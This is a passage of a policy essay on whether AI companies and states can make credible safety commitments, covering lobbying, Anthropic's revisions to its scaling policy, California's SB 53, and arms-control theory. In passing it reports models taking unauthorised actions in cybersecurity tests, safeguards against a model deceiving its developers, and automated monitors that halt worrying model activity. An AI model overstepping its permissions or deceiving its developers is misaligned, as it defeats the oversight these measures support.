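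A law could follow the experiment more closely by having the government assign evaluators at random, pay them from a fund that developers finance, and order a second team to repeat some tests. This would be harder for AI than for pollution. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. Competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a second opinion would not always reveal whether the first evaluator had been lenient. Random assignment could also send a model to a team without the right expertise, since few people can do this work. The government could reduce that risk by drawing at random from a short list of qualified teams for each type of danger.

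### What is known about AI companies' influence

The most detailed study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), is based on the opinions of 17 AI policy experts interviewed about the industry's influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information.

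These figures show how many experts mentioned each method, which is weak evidence of how well it works. People who take part in policy debates may also be quick to see capture when they lose. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* notes that the interest groups involved in making rules are the most likely to allege capture in public. Still, the experts' main fear was corrosive capture, the form that would steadily weaken flexible rules.

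AI companies are spending more to influence policy. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had spent $1.76 million on lobbying the US government in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total. Election spending is much larger. In August 2025, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political organisation with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival organisation that supports candidates who want stronger rules. The industry is therefore funding both sides, although far more of this money supports weaker rules.

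Evidence that lobbying changed a rule is harder to find. In June 2023 TIME published a document in which OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The text that the European Parliament approved that month didn't treat them that way. OpenAI got the result it wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, and the lawmakers may have found the argument convincing. It is just as unclear whether lobbying caused the delay to the EU's high-risk duties.

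### A fixed statute can favour the industry too

Legislators made all these European decisions, which weakens the argument that fixing rules in a statute protects them from capture. Stigler's evidence also came largely from statutes. In the early 1930s, when railways were fighting competition from lorries, Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations. A lorry that served only one station, and so didn't compete with the railway, could carry 14,000 pounds.

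Carpenter and Moss note that once a statute favours an industry, other groups will find it very hard to steer the agency back towards the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging an agency by whether it follows the intent of the laws it enforces, but by that test an agency that faithfully applied a law written for the industry would look free of capture. Laffont and Tirole's model doesn't cover statutes that favour an industry, because it assumes the legislature wants the best for society, which they admit is an oversimplification.

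Companies also gain more from influencing a rule that lasts. If a loophole saves an industry €10 million a year, it is worth €20 million in a rule that officials will correct after two years, and €100 million in a statute that nobody amends for ten. Companies would therefore be willing to spend more to get the loophole into the statute, although they would only have to succeed once.

Legislators usually vote in public and can be voted out, so Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation by elected lawmakers is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency. Agencies are instead checked by public comment and court review, whereas Congress can add a loophole to a long bill without explaining it. But an agency can also serve an industry by doing nothing, which attracts less scrutiny. Moss and Carpenter mention a proposal for the White House to review agencies' failures to act as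 well as their new rules.

Aircraft certification shows how a statute can entrench an industry's preferences. In October 2018, about three weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, a new federal law made it harder for the FAA to take back work it had delegated to manufacturers. The New York Times later reported that Boeing had lobbied for the change. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, so the law can't have caused the crashes. But it limited officials' discretion shortly before they needed it, and Congress didn't tighten the rules on delegation until December 2020.

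## Whether companies keep safety pledges they can rewrite

An AI developer that wants to loosen its own safety framework has to persuade only its board, while an aircraft maker that wants looser certification rules has to persuade Congress or a regulator. Company pledges therefore test whether a promise can be credible when its maker is free to amend it. A company can let down the people who rely on a pledge by ignoring it or by rewriting it before having to act on it.

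### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and created no way to check whether the companies kept them.

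Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 52 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent (8 of a possible 48 points) and 11 of them scored nothing.

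A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its pledges. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some companies barely develop models of their own. The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, since companies might have tested their models anyway. But other people can rely on a promise only if they can tell whether the company is keeping it. A rival deciding whether to match these companies' security spending would have found too little public evidence to tell whether most of them were spending anything.

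### If a model becomes dangerous, then pause

Each company can rewrite its own safety framework alone, which it could not do with the White House commitments. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

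The policy consisted of if-then promises. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

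The promise had an escape clause. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if even one other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

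### Revisions shortly before a promise fell due

Anthropic also made less noticeable changes. In October 2024, it admitted it had fallen short of its policy in a few ways. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for, and it replaced that margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic said that rushing had made its tests worse and that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

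In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. That same month it amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, and that few employees would be capable of stealing one.

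These explanations are plausible, and people often learn what is wrong with a rule when they first try to apply it. But a promise also looks most burdensome shortly before it falls due, which is when Kydland and Prescott would expect whoever made it to reconsider. An outsider reading Anthropic's change log can't tell how much each of these reasons contributed to the changes.

Anthropic kept a demanding promise when it activated ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) writes that it took this precaution without being sure that its models had passed the relevant threshold. To meet the standard, it developed increasingly accurate filters for users' requests and the model's answers. The pledge therefore seems to have changed the company's behaviour while the burden was, in Anthropic's view, reasonable. The company rewrote the policy when it expected the next safeguards to be far more burdensome.

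### What changed in version 3.0

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. If a model did cross the threshold, the company would have to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on this kind of risk for Opus 4.6 anyway.

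Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that threshold with a much higher one. A model would now meet it only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic also dropped the implied promise to pause, and moved a security standard, designed to stop hostile states from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

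The company kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It also kept a channel for employees to report violations. The board must approve any change to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board's members.

The main addition was a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. The reports also cover models available only to its staff, if those models add significantly to the risk. A report needs review by outside experts only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic also began publishing a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and stressed that the goals were not "hard commitments".

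### Why Anthropic said it had to change

Anthropic's main argument is that no developer can make AI safe alone. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Some safeguards may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that its strictest security standard was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

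Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy discouraged honesty. In an invented example, a company has evidence that its model has crossed a danger threshold. Disclosing this would trigger a pause that costs the company 100. If it stays silent, there is a 30 per cent chance that outsiders find out, and the scandal would cost it 150. Silence therefore costs 45 on average, so the company says nothing. If the threshold triggered only a published report and some extra security, at a cost of 20, the company would be better off disclosing the evidence. A harsh promise can therefore produce less safety than a mild one if the company bound by it also decides when it applies.

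The argument about competitors supports making a promise conditional on what they do, but it doesn't settle whether a company should start with strong safeguards or wait for competitors to adopt them. If two developers each promise strong safeguards unless the other has weak ones, and both start strong, neither has grounds to relax. But if each promises strong safeguards only after the other has adopted them, two developers that start with weak safeguards never have to improve. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic moved from the first kind of promise to the second.

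The new version also requires "strong evidence" about all relevant competitors before Anthropic has to match their precautions, so the policy now favours going ahead when the company is unsure about them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to know whether the condition applies.

### Honesty about a promise the company would not keep

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow, and they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They value the Risk Reports, which no other leading developer had matched in a structured way. But they also recognise that a company that kept a promise to pause, at great expense, would have convinced people that the danger was real. A company that reports high risk but releases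 the model anyway is unlikely to have the same effect.

They also argue that Anthropic, which sets its own goals and grades its own progress, could have promised more without depending on its competitors. For example, it could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment would put it far behind in a race, and outsiders could check both more easily than a claim that risk is acceptable.

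Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly ignoring the old policy, but argues that Anthropic broke promises other people had acted on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told him that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained in an earlier discussion that the conditions for a pause were vague, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were very clear. Hubinger has since said that he was describing what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

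The policy had always allowed revisions, so Anthropic can say it followed the text. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the company benefited when people believed the stronger version. Someone who took a job there in 2023, or stopped campaigning against it, can't undo that decision. They are in a similar position to the owners of Spain's solar plants, but with no contract or treaty to rely on. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon a policy that could not work, but that people should still hold the company to account for making the promise.

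Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it by arguing that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments well. This is the general argument for revisable rules, and he may be right. His argument also implies that the company should not have described its earlier promises as commitments.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made promises that depend on competitors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company might not adopt them if others don't. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections.

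| Framework | What competitors have to do | What the company may or must then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Come close to causing a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the danger and press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | May decide not to adopt some of its own |
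| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements after several checks and a public statement |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All have strong safeguards for their highly capable models | Must match them, and delay its own models until it does |

OpenAI's clause comes closest to bounded discretion. Before relaxing any safeguard, the company has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to remain more protective than the competitor. That last limit is weak if the competitor has hardly any safeguards, because OpenAI could exceed them and still do very little. Google DeepMind's clause is the hardest for outsiders to check, since it doesn't say how many companies would have to fall short or whether Google DeepMind would disclose a change in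 its approach.

If each leading developer can do less because another has done less, one company's lapse can spread to the others. Williams and Freund have a related worry that other companies might cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger thresholds. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

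The institute has taken a side in the debate over AI development. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share its concerns about advanced AI. This matters more for the grades, which are judgements, than for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check against the companies' documents. Anthropic's change log confirms the finding about Anthropic. The grades also don't show whether a company keeps its promises. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, the best of the nine, although the report recommended that the company reverse the change to its pause commitment.

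### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes gave other people more control over the company. In April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Other changes gave insiders less information. From July, Anthropic had to share the complete reports with at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company.

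Anthropic also kept adjusting its threshold for automated research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is met if AI could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

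On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A few days earlier METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

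This supports the argument about perverse incentives, because Anthropic declared a serious threshold met soon after reducing the consequences of doing so. The critics can use the same evidence, because Anthropic made the declaration only once it no longer implied a pause. In version 3.4, the company's plans for this threshold are security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, stress tests of its safeguards, and Risk Reports that outsiders review.

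### The pause that no pledge required

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down after all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

News reports described the measure differently. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described a delay in training. The essay's own paragraph on the delay, reproduced in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns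 from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This would normally delay the model's release too, but the paragraph places no restriction on models the company has already trained.

Anthropic wants to use the delay to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, which means getting it to act on its developers' intentions and values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. It will try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

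Nothing in version 3.4 seems to have required the delay. The policy requires Anthropic to hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, but Amodei writes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company would also have to wait if all its competitors had stronger safeguards, and it hasn't claimed that they do. Amodei says no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic was using its freedom to pause even where the policy didn't require it, which it had spelled out in April.

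A six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company that might be three months ahead, since it uses up almost half that lead. The cost to investors is less clear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests shareholders expected little damage, but a single morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

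The delay counts against the view that a company without a binding promise will always race ahead. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is unclear whether a six-week delay with a possible extension meets that condition.

But the delay is weaker evidence for commitment, because nobody could have planned around it. A competitor that wanted to slow down in October only if Anthropic did too had no reason to expect that Anthropic would. The delay affects credibility mainly by changing what people expect next. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be a cautious company, which would delay such a model 60 per cent of the time, or an ordinary one, which would do so 20 per cent of the time. The delay raises the observer's estimate of the chance that Anthropic is cautious from 50 to 75 per cent,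 but raises the expected chance of another delay only from 40 to 50 per cent.

A pledge could include a published test for when training may resume. Anthropic set similar conditions earlier in 2026, when it paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to other teams after its models took unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. If Anthropic published such criteria for the January decision, outsiders could judge whether it had restarted for the reasons it gave.

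OpenAI has made one kind of pause partly automatic. According to Fortune (2026), its new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity, and stop the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. The company can still change the software, but a manager facing a deadline cannot avoid the pause just by reinterpreting a written pledge.

### How California enforces a company's own words

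A state can also make a company keep its pledge for as long as the pledge stands. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the company identifies dangerous abilities and protects its model weights, but lets the company decide how strict to be. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance and protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

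Amodei says Anthropic supported this approach because detailed rules written too early might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. SB 53 avoids that problem by making a developer's framework enforceable while letting the developer change it at any time. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, an arrangement that the FRONTIER Act would copy at federal level.

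Under SB 53, as under that bill, a company could weaken a promise, release a model at once and explain itself later. The law mainly stops companies from departing from their promises in secret. This would have helped with the White House commitments, where outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had done anything. It does much less about changes like the one Anthropic made in February, which was public from the start.

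Companies can also choose which of their promises to put in the documents the law requires. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and describes its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If it broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, the attorney general would probably have to rely on the ban on misleading statements. This gives a company a reason to limit the required document to what it is sure to do and put its ambitions in the voluntary one.

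### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 was about what a company's own safety framework meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "high" cybersecurity abilities under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

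OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work on its own over long periods, and it believed this one could not. The company said it was confident it complied with SB 53.

The allegation doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, and the company's reading may well be what it intended. But a company that writes its own rule has a strong advantage in disputes over its meaning, and it can settle the question for the future by editing the text. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so the people who noticed the apparent breach could not ask a court to decide. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, companies would have a reason to write them clearly.

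### A shared limit on capability

A common limit could remove the excuse that competitors are moving ahead. On the day Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

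The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually appear the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

For example, if a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4, which is the same uncertainty as picking between four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would presumably set how low a model's perplexity could get before the developer had to prove that its safeguards were good enough.

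Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Kaplan also expects that relying on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks instead of predicting text. A company could then make its model much better at hacking, for instance, while barely changing its perplexity. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness.

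A better measure would still leave open who decides when to change the limit. If the developers decide among themselves, each will have a reason to argue for a higher one as its next model approaches the current limit. They could make the agreement more credible by giving the decision to an outside body and agreeing in advance on what evidence it would need.

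## Whether rival states can rely on rules that may change

An outside body might get American developers to respect a shared limit, but it could do little about developers in China unless the Chinese government took part. Companies in one country can ask its courts to enforce an agreement, but governments can't count on any court to do that, so each has to consider what happens if it keeps a promise and its rival doesn't.

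Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares rival states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. A sheriff could make peace possible by punishing whoever shot first. Without one, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. People who expect to meet again often cooperate because they can punish cheating later. That doesn't work here, because a gunslinger who keeps the promise may be killed and so unable to punish the one who broke it.

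Fearon doubts that fear of a surprise attack alone often causes war, and gives more weight to shifts in power. Suppose two states divide something that yields 1 a year. Each values next year's yield at nine-tenths of this year's, so all the yields together are worth 10 today. A war would cost each side 1, and the winner would take everything. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth 4 to each and a permanent equal split is worth 5.

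Now suppose that from next year state A will have an 80 per cent chance of winning. A could then demand nine-tenths of the yield, because B would get no more by fighting than by accepting the last tenth. Even if A gave B everything this year, peace would be worth only 1.9 to B, so B does better to attack at once. In Fearon's model, B attacks whenever

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, *c* is what war costs B, and δ is the weight each side gives next year compared with this one. In the example the left side is 0.22 and the right side 0.01. A would gladly promise to keep the equal split for ever, which is better for it than a war now. B can't believe the promise, because A will have no reason to keep it next year.

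AI could cause such a shift if it gave one state a lasting military lead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. The size of the risk depends on how long such a lead would last, which nobody knows. Even a state that isn't contemplating war has good reason not to slow down first if it thinks a small lead today could become a decisive one.

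### Promises abroad and law at home

A government that promises another state it will restrain its AI companies has to do so through its own law, and its successor may not want to keep the promise. In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt study negotiations by governments that may lose the next election, and give the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as examples of what can go wrong.

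In another invented example, a state gains 20 if it and its rival both hold back, and loses 30 if it holds back alone. It will agree only if it thinks the rival has more than a 60 per cent chance of keeping the bargain. The rival's present government is 90 per cent likely to keep it, but the next one is only 60 per cent likely to, so the chance that both do is 54 per cent and the state refuses. If a statute made the next government 70 per cent likely to keep the bargain, the chance that both do would be 63 per cent and the state would agree. A legislature can therefore help its own diplomats by making a rule harder to repeal.

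The US government has recently relied on faster methods. It dropped its rule on chip exports after four months, and in June 2026 it used a letter to restrict two Anthropic models and further letters to release them. The ability to tighten controls quickly would help a government carry out an agreement, but a rival will worry more about how quickly that government can loosen them.

Even an ally has had to adjust to such changes. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Because this was only a request, officials could make and withdraw it without changing any law.

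The reversal was good for Britain, but it weakens the case for using such an institute to reassure a rival. China might accept British tests as evidence about American models, but it would be foolish to rely on them if Washington could ask companies to stop taking part.

Statutes can also make international commitments harder to keep. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If the United States agreed with other countries to cover smaller training runs, it would need a new law to lower the threshold as promised.

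### Why a way out can bring states in

Trade negotiators have usually built flexibility into their agreements, although the argument so far suggests that states should make them as rigid as possible. Almost all trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a government suspend a promise under stated conditions without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain these clauses by uncertainty about domestic politics. A government that opens its markets can't tell how hard its industries will press for protection in five years. If it couldn't give in temporarily, it might have to leave the agreement, or might never sign it.

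Governments have to face a penalty for using the escape clause, or they would use it all the time. Suppose breaking a rule is worth 4 to a government in an ordinary year and 25 in a political crisis, and that by leaving the agreement it would lose future cooperation worth 20.

| Cost of using the escape clause | In an ordinary year | In a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No escape clause | Keeps the rule | Leaves the agreement |
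| 2 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 10 | Keeps the rule | Uses the clause and then returns |
| 22 | Keeps the rule | Leaves the agreement |

Lohmann's penalty for overriding a central banker works in much the same way, but a government can withdraw from a treaty and not from its own central bank, so an excessive penalty is more dangerous between states. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent trade barriers in return. Rosendorff and Milner argue that by accepting this penalty, the country signals that it intends to comply again. Its partners tolerate the lapse partly because they may want to use the same clause later.

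Escape clauses also make the first negotiation easier. The longer an agreement will bind its members, the harder each bargains over the terms, because a bad deal will hurt for longer. Members who know they can get temporary relief have less reason to hold out for better terms.

The comparison between trade and AI agreements fails because temporarily suspending an AI limit can give a state a lasting advantage. A government can remove a tariff the following year, and its partners will have lost some sales. A state that suspended a limit on training for six months would keep the new model after returning to the agreement, and no payment would take that advantage away. Rosendorff and Milner mention that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, had no escape clauses.

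An AI agreement could still include escape clauses for duties whose breach does little lasting harm. For example, it might let a state postpone an inspection during a national emergency if the state accepted two inspections afterwards. Letting the state train a more powerful model would be much riskier.

### Agreements that end or come up for renegotiation

States can also limit how long a promise lasts. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models two states that can learn how an agreement will divide the gains between them only by trying it. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they gain from a short first agreement that they can renegotiate. But if other events also affect the results, the states may be unable to tell what the agreement has done, and this "noise" makes renegotiation less useful.

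Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested the argument on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. States were more likely to set an end date when they faced more uncertainty and were less willing to take risks. In Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016), which uses a random sample from the same four fields, the typical agreement has an end date and allows withdrawal but has no escape clause. Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones have an end date. Governments that want others to trust them evidently don't think their commitments have to be permanent.

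Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation* that the United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty without an end date. Switzerland replied that this was hardly conceivable when nuclear technology was developing so quickly and unpredictably. An Italian delegate warned that an "iron corset" that could not adjust to history might burst. West Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. The negotiators settled on 25 years, with a conference at the end to decide whether to extend the treaty.

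By that conference in 1995, the European allies had dropped their objections, and the parties made the treaty permanent. Experience had removed some of the allies' original fears, such as that the treaty would obstruct European integration. The opposition now came mainly from non-aligned countries, which thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. The approaching decision had given these countries some leverage. The parties still meet to review the treaty, but their 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, according to *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026) from SWP, a German research institute. SWP doesn't think this failure is catastrophic for the treaty, and a permanent treaty has the advantage of surviving a failed meeting.

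AI negotiators would face at least as much uncertainty as negotiators did in the 1960s, which favours a short first agreement. But they would also face a lot of noise, because if three years passed without an AI catastrophe, they couldn't easily tell whether the agreement had prevented one.

A more serious difficulty in applying Koremenos's model to rivals is that states in the model renegotiate in light of what they have learned, but their bargaining power stays the same. Fearon's problem arises because power changes. A state that had pulled ahead in AI during a three-year agreement could demand better terms at the end, and its rival would foresee this before signing. A short term therefore protects states from being stuck with a bad agreement, but not from a rival that gains power while the agreement is in force.

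### Keeping promises that ask for little

States keep most of their agreements, and some scholars conclude that they can cooperate without much enforcement. These scholars attribute violations mainly to unclear wording, weak administration or unexpected events, so they think help and discussion work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra with less practice chose easier music.

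States choose their treaties too. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how far states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating would bring only two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need the threat of longer punishment. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

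Many arms agreements were shallow by this measure. The first SALT agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. The second allowed the two sides' strategic weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what they had already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious, and its members often broke it. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than Japan had announced. Members of trade agreements strengthened the penalties as those agreements became deeper.

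Downs and colleagues admit they can't directly measure how tempted a state was to cheat. They also found some deep arms cuts without strong enforcement, notably at the end of the Cold War, though the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. Their argument still limits what Koremenos's evidence can prove. The evidence shows that states choose flexible terms when they are uncertain, but not that these terms make them keep promises they would otherwise have broken.

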